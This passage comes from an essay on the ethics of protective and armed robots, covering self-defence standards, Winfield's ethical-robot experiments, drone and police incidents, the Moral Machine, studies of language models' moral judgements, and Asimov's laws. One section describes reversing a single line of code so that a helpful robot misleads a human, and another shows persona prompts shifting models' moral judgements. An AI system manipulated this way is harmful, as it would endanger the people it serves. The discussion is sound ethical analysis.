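4. So a robot can use means that people may reasonably refuse, such as standing in the line of fire, moving closer for a better look, or letting the attacker shoot first.
5. So a robot will find lethal force strictly unavoidable less often than a human guard would.

If the attacker threatens only the robot, no life is at stake, so the police standard never allows the robot to kill him. If he also threatens a person, the robot should try the extra means first.

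The argument is sound, but step 4 is easy to overstate when a guard is standing behind the robot. Suppose the robot needs two more seconds to tell whether a man at the gate is an attacker. If he is, he will shoot during those seconds. In this invented example, his chance of killing a guard is 25% if the guard is standing in the open and 5% if the robot has moved in front of the guard.

| Chance that the man is an attacker | Robot shoots at once: risk of killing an innocent man | Robot waits, guard in the open: risk to guard | Robot waits in front of guard: risk to guard |
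|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 24% | 5% |

When the robot is fairly unsure, waiting is better even if the guard has no cover. But when it is nearly certain, waiting while the guard has no cover puts him at almost five times the risk that shooting at once would pose to an innocent man. If the robot moves in front of the guard, the two risks are about equal. Most of the benefit of an expendable defender therefore comes from where it stands, so a robot fixed to the gatepost would lose much of it.

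Letting the attacker fire first has the same limitation. Waiting works well if he aims at the robot, because the shot removes most of the doubt about what he intends, but it is useless if his first shot kills the guard. Attackers may also learn that the robot always waits, and plan for it.

A robot's price can't justify killing anyone, because the robot is property. A hospital with only one guard robot would have none if it were destroyed, so the hospital should buy a second. The robot may defend itself only when disabling it could let an attacker reach the person behind it, because it is then defending that person, and only if the danger to the person is also imminent.

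### An innocent attacker, a mistake and an owner who started it

Suppose someone drugs a man's drink, and the drug makes him hallucinate and attack the guard with an axe. The man is dangerous but has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several views of whether he may be killed. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that the man would violate the guard's rights by killing him, even though the man isn't at fault, so the guard or anyone else may kill the man first. McMahan and Michael Otsuka hold that the man keeps his right not to be killed because he isn't morally responsible for the threat. Jonathan Quong argues that the guard may give his own life extra weight, and so may kill the man even though the man hasn't lost any rights.

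Quong's argument is hard to apply to a robot, because a robot has no life of its own to favour. Philosophers disagree about whether a stranger may act on the victim's special permission. For a robot, the answer could depend on whether it counts as the guard's weapon, like a pistol, or as a third party that the state has posted. The police standard avoids the problem because it depends only on how dangerous the man is. That is probably the right rule for a robot, but the man's innocence is a strong reason for the robot to accept more damage before it uses a weapon. If it can take a few blows from an axe while the guard gets away, it has no need to kill the man.

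In another case, the cook comes home late with a shovel, and the robot wrongly predicts that he is about to hit the guard with it. The law often excuses people who make honest and reasonable mistakes of this kind. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, because they wrongly believed that the three were about to set off a bomb. Heyns reports that the European Court of Human Rights did not find that the soldiers violated the right to life by shooting, since they had acted in good faith. But it did find that the authorities violated that right in how they organised and controlled the operation.

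A robot has no good faith for a court to take into account. If it kills the cook by mistake, the explanation lies in its training data, its settings or the decision to post it there, all of which are part of how the operation was organised. An army or police force therefore shouldn't be able to excuse the robot's mistake as it might excuse a frightened soldier's. If the cook sees the gun turning towards him and smashes the camera with his shovel, he is defending himself, and the robot must not treat the blow as proof that he was a threat.

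In the third case, a guard robot's owner attacks his neighbour with a baseball bat, and she raises a spade to defend herself. Her force is justified, and hurting her would make the robot an accomplice. The robot could misjudge this if it looks only at the last second of video, which shows a spade above its owner's head and what appears to be an imminent attack on him. But if she keeps hitting him after he has dropped the bat and fallen over, he regains a claim to protection.

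Provocation by words is less clear. Suppose the owner wants his neighbour to throw a punch so that his robot can hurt her, and he insults her mother to provoke it. Kimberly Ferzan argues that someone who deliberately provokes an attack loses the right to defend himself against the response he predicted, though not against anything worse. Lisa Hecht objects that this can treat a person who provokes with insults more harshly than one who throws the first punch. On Ferzan's view, a provoker who foresees a lethal response may not defend himself against it, while the puncher may, which does seem odd.

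A robot is unlikely to settle that dispute in the middle of a quarrel, but it could keep a record of the last few minutes and step between the two people without injuring either. Separating them is right whether the owner is the victim, the attacker or the provoker, so the robot doesn't have to determine who started the quarrel. A human bodyguard is less free to do this because he may be hit from both sides.

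### Winfield's robots and the hole

Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. In 2014 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues Blum and Liu tested a simple version of this duty. *Towards an ethical robot* describes their robot, which simulates the consequences of its possible actions before it chooses one.

The experiment used e-pucks, robots about the size of a hockey puck. One, the A-robot, had to cross an arena without falling into a "hole". Other e-pucks stood in for people and headed straight for the hole. Since all the robots turned aside to avoid collisions, the A-robot could save one of these "humans" by driving into its path.

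*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) gives a simplified version of the rule. Each predicted outcome for the robot or human scores 0 if they are safe, 4 if they collide and 10 if they fall. If every action is equally safe for the human, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least bad for the human, whatever happens to the robot. For example, if the human will fall (10) if the robot carries on towards its goal, but will collide with the robot (4) if it cuts across, the robot cuts across. The real robots used a weighted score that also included progress towards the goal.

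The A-robot saved the human every time when only one was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. *New Scientist* reported at the time that the A-robot lost both humans in 14 of the 33 two-human runs. That fits the percentages if it saved both in three runs and only one in 16.

The simplified rule helps explain the failures. If the robot can reach only one of the humans, saving either gives a total of 14 (4 for a collision and 10 for a fall), so the rule gives no reason to prefer one. The A-robot kept recalculating as it moved, and it sometimes wavered until both had fallen. Picking one at random and sticking with it would probably have saved more of the humans. According to Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong*, the humanoid robots in a later version also wavered and usually saved neither.

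Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the experiment as a computer simulation on a five-by-five grid, small enough for software to check every possible sequence of events. They proved that a human never fell if the robot believed the human was in danger and believed it had a clear path. They couldn't prove that no human would fall at all, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the human. This duty is more sensible than Asimov's, since nobody can be obliged to prevent harm they can't reach in time. The proof applies to the simulated grid, where one of the two humans always happened to be out of reach when both were in danger, so it doesn't settle what the robot should do when it could reach either.

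Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, called the robot minimally ethical and was careful not to claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. He thought that even minimally ethical robots could be useful. That seems fair for a robot that keeps people out of holes, because steering a person away from a hole hardly harms anyone. But some people near a hole know what they are doing. One of Winfield's colleagues was working on letting the A-robot call out a warning, so that the other robot could reply that it was fine.

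An attacker is different from a hole because stopping him may hurt him. The simplified rule adds up the scores of all the humans, regardless of which one is attacking. Suppose a death also scores 10. If a murderer is about to kill one person and the robot can stop him only by killing him, both options score 10, so the rule gives the robot no reason to save the victim rather than the murderer. If killing an innocent bystander would save two people, the rule ranks killing the bystander above letting the two die.

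So a protective robot's duty to prevent harm needs to be limited by a ban on harming people, with an exception when the three conditions of self-defence are met. Many philosophers would support putting the ban first because they think causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This means the robot is sometimes right to do nothing, even when someone will be hurt.

### One changed line of code

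A robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two 60-centimetre humanoid Nao robots. One robot played a human who had to walk to one of two places on the floor, where it would receive either a reward or a penalty. Only the other robot, the assistant, knew which place brought which.

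About once a second the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either place, or pointing to either place. It predicted where each action would leave both robots and gave each robot a score, which was higher the further that robot ended up from the wrong place. A single line of code then determined what the assistant was trying to achieve:

- Ethical: total score = the human's score
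- Competitive: total score = the assistant's own score
- Aggressive: total score = minus the human's score

The ethical assistant waved and pointed when the human was heading for the wrong place, and otherwise did nothing. The competitive one walked to the right place itself, even if this blocked the human. The aggressive one pointed to the wrong place when the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the human was already going wrong.

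Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is hardly surprising, but still conclude that the risk that hackers or dishonest manufacturers could change a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical machines at all. That goes too far, because someone could also corrupt a sentry with no ethical layer by swapping the labels "friend" and "intruder". Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a robot with explicit ethics is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules control its behaviour. This is plausible for a driverless car but less so for a machine that already carries a gun.

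Their experiment does support limiting what a protective robot can physically do. If a hacker reverses the score in a robot that carries only a shield, it may block the guard's escape. The same change could make a robot with a rifle shoot him. They discuss a safeguard in which the robot checks its ethical rules with a secure server and runs without them if the check fails, but an armed robot would need to lock its weapon in that case.

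### Missiles, Dallas and San Francisco

The most widely used automatic defences shoot at objects. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can detect and fire at an incoming missile without an operator's approval. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground, so its software in effect checks whether force is necessary. In December 2025 the Israeli army received its first Iron Beam, a laser that destroys rockets and drones.

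These systems avoid most of this section's difficulties. A missile will hit within seconds, persuasion can't stop it, and destroying it usually kills no one. But the systems can fire on people. In a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

American police have used a robot to kill a person. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After a long standoff that included negotiations and more shooting, the police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated it. Officers controlled the robot throughout, so the case is no evidence of how well a machine can judge a threat. The police chief said the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger.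 A grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

Johnson was armed, had said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs, so the danger was real and killing him was not disproportionate. It is harder to show that killing him was strictly unavoidable. Because a robot could approach him, no officer had to, which weakened the main reason for killing him quickly. The police might have sent the robot with tear gas, or kept him surrounded for longer. Either could have failed, and he might have shot someone else in the meantime. But Dallas shows that an expendable machine can make killing easier as well as less necessary, depending on what people attach to it.

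San Francisco debated in advance whether police robots should be allowed to kill. On 29 November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use remote-controlled robots for deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option. The police said they might equip robots with explosives but had no plans to fit guns. A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The rejected policy required an imminent danger to life, but its test of necessity was weaker than "strictly unavoidable" and was also muddled, because a risk can't outweigh an option.

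In 2025 Florida funded a trial of a less dangerous design for schools. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, keeps small drones inside school buildings, and its pilots can fly them remotely at a gunman. The drones carry pepper spray instead of bullets and can also ram him. If a pilot mistakes a frightened pupil for the gunman, the pupil will probably be hurt but should survive.

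## Moral judgements that differ between cultures

Suppose the army moves the depot robot to a country its designers have never visited. The robot's rules stay the same, but people there dress differently, fire rifles for different reasons, and may disagree with the designers about whom a robot should protect.

Some people value things that others don't. Under the customary code of the Pashtuns in Afghanistan and Pakistan, for example, a host must protect a guest from the guest's enemies, while many people elsewhere recognise no such duty. People may also share values but weigh them differently. Nearly everyone wants to save both a child and an old man, but not everyone would save the child first. People who share values and weigh them the same way may still interpret a situation differently. Two guards may be equally unwilling to shoot a wedding guest, but a guard who doesn't know that guests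 there fire into the air in celebration may shoot one.

Misreadings are the easiest of these differences to correct, because why the guests are firing is a question of fact, and someone nearby knows the answer.

### The same sight, read differently

In July 2002 an American gunship attacked a village in the Afghan district of Deh Rawud, where families had gathered for a wedding. Afghan officials counted 48 dead. Villagers said that guests had been shooting into the air to celebrate, while American investigators concluded that someone had fired anti-aircraft guns at their planes. Both accounts could be true, but a machine that treats every muzzle flash as an attack would respond to celebratory gunfire the same way it responds to anti-aircraft fire.

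In February 2010, in the same province, the crew of a Predator drone followed three vehicles full of families, students and shopkeepers. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban, according to a transcript of the crew's conversation. Praying was almost no evidence of this, because villagers with no link to the Taliban also prayed at dawn. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. The American military counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that some passengers were women. Clothes would have helped much less in identifying the men, since Taliban fighters and farmers dressed the same way.

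Soldiers misread signals of surrender even when both armies know the same conventions. On 28 May 1982, during the Falklands War, a British lieutenant, Jim Barry, walked towards Argentine positions at Goose Green because he believed the soldiers there wanted to surrender. An Argentine officer later said he had thought the British were surrendering to him. Shooting broke out, and Barry and two of his men died. In the law of war, a white flag means only that one side wants to talk, but many soldiers take it to mean surrender.

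Carrying a rifle can be ordinary in one place and alarming in another, even within one country. In May 1997 Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old American, was herding his goats near Redford, Texas, with an old .22 rifle to keep wild dogs away. Four US Marines in camouflage were hiding nearby to watch for drug smugglers. They said he fired towards them, probably without knowing they were people, and later raised the rifle again. One of the Marines shot and killed him, and a grand jury declined to charge that Marine.

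A rifle is stronger evidence that someone is an attacker in places where few villagers carry one. Suppose two of every 100 people who pass the depot are attackers, and 90% of attackers carry a visible rifle. In a country where 1% of villagers also carry one, about 65% of the people with rifles are attackers, but in a country where 60% of villagers do, only 3% are. If an army moved the robot from the first country to the second without changing its settings, the robot would be wrong about nearly everyone it saw with a rifle.

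Before a robot is sent to an area, people who know the area should check what it counts as a sign of hostility and how it gives warnings, and testers should use local footage. Annia Ciezadlo, an American journalist in Baghdad, described in 2005 how Iraqi drivers sometimes accelerated at checkpoints because soldiers were screaming at them in a language they didn't understand, and they thought the soldiers wanted them to leave. A robot that shouts "stop" in the wrong language may also cause drivers to accelerate, and then treat them as a threat for doing so.

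### The Moral Machine

Differences in values are harder to measure. The largest attempt, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car was going to kill one of two groups, each of one to five people or animals, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, athletic or large people, and people of high or low social status. The program also varied three other factors, for a total of nine: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. After the site opened in June 2016, the researchers collected 39.61 million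 decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues reported over 2.3 million participants.

They measured each preference with the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. For age, this is the probability that people spare the young characters minus the probability that they spare the old ones, averaged over the other features that varied. An AMCE of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that everybody always spared the young. The result was 0.49, which means that in a straight choice between young and old, people spared the young about three times in four.

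The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to spare women, athletes and executives, though less strongly. When the researchers ranked individual characters by how often people spared them, a baby in a pushchair came first, a dog came slightly ahead of a criminal, and a cat came last.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and let a program group those with similar scores on the nine factors. It found three clusters:

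- *Western*: North America and much of Europe.
- *Eastern*: mainly countries with Confucian or Islamic traditions, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- *Southern*: Latin America, together with France and some territories that France has influenced.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and athletic people unusually strongly. Their preference for humans over pets was much weaker than in the other two clusters, but all three clusters still favoured humans and differed only in how strongly.

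Preferences also varied with national conditions. People in countries with wider gaps between rich and poor were more willing to save an executive over a homeless person. People in countries with weaker rule of law were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Age, sex, income, education, politics and religion mattered little by comparison. Among the 492,921 respondents who answered questions about themselves, none of these six characteristics reversed any preference.

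### What the Moral Machine can't settle

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to the site chose to take part and don't represent their countries. But they argue that the clusters match cultural groupings that other researchers found by other methods, and that countries culturally closer to the United States had scores closer to the American one (a correlation of 0.49). They also argue that visitors to such a site resemble the early buyers of self-driving cars. That is a fair defence for a carmaker, but it doesn't apply to the depot robot, because the villagers on the road aren't going to buy it, and a village with poor internet access probably contributed few responses.

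The dilemmas also assume certainty about who is a doctor and who will die, whereas the sentry can't tell a rifle from a shovel. The researchers call the assumption unrealistic but say the experiment would have been unmanageable without it. One of them, Azim Shariff, gave a better answer when he told the news service Inside Science that a car almost never faces a stark choice between two deaths, but its position on the road slightly shifts risk between cyclists and passengers. Over millions of journeys, more of one group will die. He calls this the statistical trolley problem. The sentry raises the same problem, because a lower threshold for firing shifts risk from guards to villagers every night.

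A more damaging objection is that the format forced people to choose between two groups. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this created the apparent preference for some human lives over others. When they also let people say that the car should treat both groups alike, most people wanted equal treatment regardless of sex, age or status. The Moral Machine team replied that the wording of that option was loaded, and that different wording reduced its support by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A drop that large shows that the wording matters a good deal, but the original dilemmas gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. Visitors who agreed to answer more questions afterwards could move a slider for each factor, such as between a baby and an elderly person, but the 2018 paper didn't analyse those answers. Its results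 on age and status are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that people want a machine to discriminate. The result on pets is safer because the objection is about unequal treatment of humans.

Finally, a popular answer may be wrong. The researchers agree that public preferences shouldn't necessarily decide policy. They say only that policymakers must know them, because people won't accept cars whose ethics they dislike. Germany's 2017 rules for automated driving reject one of the strongest preferences by forbidding distinctions based on age. Hardly anyone would program a car to run over a convicted thief to save a dog if they had to defend the choice in public.

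### Judgements about war and about robots

In 2016 the ICRC surveyed more than 17,000 people in 16 countries about the rules of war. It asked whether it is wrong to attack enemy fighters in populated towns or villages knowing that many civilians would die. In countries affected by war, 78% said it was wrong, compared with about half in the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Presumably both groups value civilian lives, but people who might be bombed give those lives more weight. An army that bases its proportionality threshold on opinion at home is therefore likely to set a laxer one than the people near the target would choose.

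People also judge robots differently from humans, and at least one such difference appears in more than one culture. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), by Takanori Komatsu, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, compares Japanese and American judgements of a case in which a human or a robot can save several people by causing the death of one. In both countries, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to intervene. This is awkward for designers who want a robot to hold fire whenever it is unsure. The agreement between the two countries is reassuring, but both are rich and industrial, and the case was an imaginary accident. People in a village under occupation might judge an armed foreign robot differently.

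### What language models have picked up

A robot that plans its actions with a language model inherits the model's moral preferences. Several research groups have given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas and measured how much the models' answers differ from people's.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and tried them on 19 models. They used six of the Moral Machine's contrasts and recorded how often each model made a particular choice, such as saving humans over pets. This gives six numbers between 0 and 1 for the model and six for people. Their misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the two sets:

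misalignment = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²]

where *m* stands for the model's numbers and *h* for the human ones. It runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 families, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points on each contrast.

GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it nearly always gave the same answer to the same kind of question. The score measures how closely a model's choices match people's, so saving humans over pets every time lowered its score, because people sometimes save the pet. Jin and colleagues say plainly that the human answers describe what people chose, not what a machine should do. For anyone who believes that human life should always come first, always saving the human is a point in GPT-4o Mini's favour.

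Language affected the answers. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, gave animals more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese than in any others. But models did about as well in rarely spoken languages as in common ones. The study's matching of languages to countries is weak, because Spain and Mexico share a language and the researchers had to average over all the languages of a country. Rewording also changed the answers. When the researchers phrased each dilemma in five ways for two of the Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76% of cases. If a sentry robot's decisions change when an officer rephrases an order, they don't reflect the values of any culture.

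Larger models resemble people more, but the improvement is slow. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models, with between 270 million and a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). He calculated nine AMCEs for each and measured the distance from the worldwide human average. If *D* is that distance and *S* the model's size, then roughly

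*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering did better, especially small ones, which matters for a robot that has to carry its own computer. Takemoto notes that most of the human answers came from Western countries, so part of what larger models get closer to is a Western average.

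Giving a model a persona can also change its moral judgements. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer as contrasting personas, such as a conservative and a progressive. They then measured the distance between each pair's sets of nine AMCEs, which they call the *moral decision distance*. For GPT-4o, this distance reached 0.48 for politics, although real conservatives and progressives answer these dilemmas much alike. The progressive persona reversed the model's usual preference for saving people of high status. If an army begins a model's instructions with "you are a loyal soldier", it may therefore change the model's moral judgements as well as its tone.

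Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, try to put this sensitivity to use. Their method adapts a model to a country without retraining it:

1. The model considers each dilemma as four people from the country: a young one, a middle-aged one, an old one and an average citizen. The descriptions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.
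2. The method averages how strongly the model favours each option across the four.
3. It searches for a small adjustment that none of the four would strongly reject, and shrinks it if two separate searches disagree.
4. It pulls each answer towards the answers it has already given for that country.

The method brought all seven models closer to local people's moral judgements across 20 countries, based on the same kind of misalignment score that Jin and colleagues used. Six models improved by 10 to 24%, and the smallest model improved by 3%. Nearly all the gain came from the averaging and the pull towards earlier answers. Leaving out the third step very slightly improved the average score.

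It is less clear whether the models learned much about each country. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the wrong country's profile, its score worsened by at most 0.003, compared with an overall improvement of about 0.07 to 0.09. The larger version's score worsened by about 0.02. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that less extreme answers score better. Models tend to answer these dilemmas more one-sidedly than whole populations do, so anything that makes a model more moderate brings its answers closer to those of almost every population.

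The four studies report distances that look alike but measure different things:

| Study | The distance is between | Numbers compared | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | A model using a country's languages, and people in that country | 6, from 0 to 1 | 2.45 |
| Takemoto | A model and the worldwide human average | 9, from −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Kim and colleagues | The same model playing two opposite characters | 9, from −1 to 1 | 6 |
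| Dao-Sy and colleagues | A model adapted to a country, and people in that country | 6, from 0 to 1 | 2.45 |

None of these distances measures whether a model's answers are right.

### Four answers to disagreement, tried on a wedding

Suppose a rebel commander comes to a wedding in the village beside the depot. He is a lawful target, and the guests are shooting into the air. The robot could kill him from the gate, but it would probably kill one guest as well. The robot belongs to a foreign army, and most people in that army's home country would accept the guest's death, but most of the villagers wouldn't. The villagers also believe that nobody may kill a man under his host's protection.

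**The robot could follow international law.** Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which makes the law of war the closest thing to a moral code that all governments have accepted. It handles much of this case well. The guests are still civilians if they fire into the air, and the duty of precaution may require the robot to wait until the commander leaves, if that is feasible. If this is the only chance, the legal test is whether one death is excessive for the military advantage, and reasonable commanders from different countries may disagree. The law also doesn't cover a host's duty to his guest, so it doesn't require the army to consider the villagers' objection, though the army is free to do so.

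**Averaging everyone's judgements** requires somebody to decide who gets a vote. If 300 villagers would accept no civilian deaths and 30 million foreigners would accept three, the average is almost three, and the villagers, whose lives are at risk, have practically no influence on it. Giving only the villagers a vote would solve that problem, but the guard behind the robot would then have no vote.

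Votes can also contradict each other. Suppose three people agree that the robot should shoot only if the man is really the commander and the guest's death would be acceptable:

| | Is he the commander? | Is the death acceptable? | Should the robot shoot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

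The robot shoots if the programmer combines the votes on the two questions, but not if he combines the votes on the final decision. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and collecting more votes doesn't reliably remove it. Surveys are still useful for finding out where people disagree, but a lethal decision shouldn't depend on which votes the programmer chose to combine.

A robot adapted to the place where it works would know about celebratory gunfire, and it would spare the commander while he was a guest. Adaptation is clearly right for interpreting the scene, but it is much more doubtful for values, because it can mean siding with the majority against the people who most need protection. Suppose that most villagers look down on an ethnic minority whose members are serving the food, and would be less troubled if one of them died. A robot that copied local opinion would need less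 reason to endanger a waiter than a guest. The Moral Machine found a milder version of this bias, a stronger preference for high-status people in unequal countries.

Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that alignment with a population's preferences doesn't make those preferences legitimate, and that a system using their method must never infer a person's values from their nationality. On the two models for which they checked this, their method went against at least one of its four imaginary citizens in just over half of the dilemmas. Those citizens are only prompts, but in a village the method could go against real minorities.

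**Act only where moral views agree.** The villagers and the foreigners disagree about killing the commander, so the robot holds fire. This is a good result while he is eating and dancing, because although he may attack someone next week, people have time to look for another way to stop him. But suppose he draws a pistol and aims it at the guard. If the villagers think that even this doesn't end the host's duty to protect him, the two groups still disagree, and the robot lets the guard die. Tolmeijer and colleagues pointed out that doing nothing also has moral weight, and people in Japan and the United States seem inclined to blame a robot for it. Strict agreement would also give a veto to anyone with a monstrous opinion. Requiring only 90% agreement, for example, would remove that veto, but someone would again have to decide who gets to vote.

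Each answer is useful for a different part of the robot's job. The law can set the outer limit on force, and the robot can use local knowledge to interpret gunfire or prayer. Within the legal limit, serious disagreement is a good reason to hold fire when nobody's life is in immediate danger. When someone's life is in immediate danger, the conditions for protective force give better guidance than a poll. The robot may use force to stop the commander from shooting the guard if nothing less harmful would work, whatever the village thinks of the host's duty. This does override the villagers' judgement with a foreign one, and they could fairly object. But the guard has the most to lose at that moment, and he hasn't agreed to die for the host's duty.

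### Whether disagreement means that no answer is correct

Some people would say that the wedding has no right answer, only a village answer and a foreign one. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument for something like this view in *Ethics* (1977). Put simply, it runs:

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies.
2. The best explanation is that people approve of the way of life they grew up in, and not that some societies perceive moral facts better than others.
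3. So there are probably no objective moral facts to perceive.

The first step is true but proves little by itself. People have disagreed for centuries about what causes disease, and some of them were wrong. So the argument depends on the second step, but many apparent moral disagreements have a different explanation. The Predator crew and the families in the vehicles didn't need different values to disagree about what prayer meant, and that disagreement should have disappeared once someone explained the prayer.

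Mackie could reply that some disagreements would remain however much people knew. The villagers and the foreigners might know exactly the same facts about the commander and still disagree about hospitality. That is a reasonable reply, and a disagreement that lasts among well-informed people should make both sides less confident. But one side may still be mistaken, perhaps because it has never had to live with the consequences. The ICRC's survey suggests that experience of war changes how people weigh civilian deaths, and it would be odd to assume that people without that experience judge just as well.

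Even if Mackie is right that no moral rule is objectively correct, it doesn't follow that a robot should copy the morality of whatever country it is in. "Respect local values" is itself a moral rule, so it wouldn't be objectively correct either. The army would still have to choose what its robot does at the wedding, and the guest's family could still demand that the army justify that choice.

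## Human life before property, animals and machines

People in all three of the Moral Machine's country clusters preferred saving humans to saving pets. The human priority rule turns that kind of preference into a strict instruction. A robot that follows it chooses in two steps:

1. It compares its possible actions by the danger each poses to human life, and discards all but the safest.
2. If several actions are left, it chooses among them by what they would do to property, animals and machines.

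This gives human life *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of a lower value can outweigh any amount of a higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, in which "azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow.

The rule covers three comparisons:

- *Human life over property.* A delivery robot must drive its cargo into a river if that is the only way to miss a child, whatever the cargo is worth.
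- *Human life over animals.* A car must hit a dog rather than a cyclist, and the same goes for a thousand dogs.
- *Human life over machines.* A warehouse robot must let a falling shelf crush it if that keeps the shelf off a worker.

An army would find the strict version of this rule hard to accept. An enemy saboteur who only wants to burn a depot's fuel is a lawful target, but a robot that killed him to save the fuel would be putting property above a human life. The army could argue that its soldiers will die without the fuel, in which case the choice is between human lives and the rule doesn't settle it. But if the fuel is only worth money, the rule requires the robot to let the depot burn rather than kill him, even in war.

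### The Three Laws as a strict ordering

Asimov's Three Laws also form a strict ordering, with the ban on harming humans first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last. They rank humans above the robot itself but don't mention animals or property, so a robot must obey a human who orders it to drown a dog or burn down an empty school, unless it foresees that this would harm a person.

The clause about inaction causes more trouble. In a strict ordering, the robot should consult the second law only when its options are equal under the first. They almost never are, because somebody nearby is nearly always running a risk that the robot could reduce. If the guard told the depot robot to sweep the yard, it would have to take away his cigarettes and slow down the traffic on the main road first, and it would never sweep the yard.

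Asimov described the problem in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". People at a research station work near weak radiation that is harmless for short periods, but their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The station orders some robots without the clause that forbids them to let a human come to harm through inaction. A psychologist who studies robots points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Letting go wouldn't injure him, since the robot could still save him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, and no law would forbid that.

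So a designer can't simply keep the clause or delete it. A workable duty would be more like that of a lifeguard, who must help swimmers in trouble at his own beach but doesn't have to patrol the coast or stop people from eating too much. It would also have to make the robot responsible for dangers it created, such as the falling weight.

Ranking the second law above the third causes a different failure. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* cites Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The order harms no human, so the robot has to obey, and it can't resist without hurting the bullies. Anyone who wanted to get past the depot robot could tell it to drive into the river. If the robot realised that this would endanger the guard, the first law would stop it, but a stranger who hid his plans would succeed. The laws require obedience to "human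 beings" in general and don't distinguish the robot's owner from a vandal.

As an alternative to the Three Laws, Scientific American describes a robot with several duties, each of which can override the others depending on how much is at stake. A care-home robot that fetches drinks goes to recharge when its battery is low and nobody needs anything urgently, but helping a resident in distress comes before both tasks. Under the Three Laws, the robot would always put a request for a drink before recharging, and would keep fetching drinks until its battery ran out.

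Even Asimov's first robot story about the laws didn't treat them as a strict ordering. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story, in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch something that the crew on Mercury badly needs. There is danger at the source, and he runs in circles around it. If obedience (the second law) strictly outranked survival (the third), he would have walked straight in. Asimov's explanation was that the order had been casual and that the makers had strengthened the third law because Speedy was so expensive. The two laws acted as weights that balanced at a certain distance from the danger. The first law did take strict priority, and Speedy broke out of the loop to save a crew member who had put himself in danger.

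### The rule in German traffic law

Germany has written the priority of human life into law. Since 2021, section 1e of its Road Traffic Act has required every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. If every option would cause harm, the system must consider how important the threatened interests are, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". Another clause forbids the system to rank people by personal characteristics.

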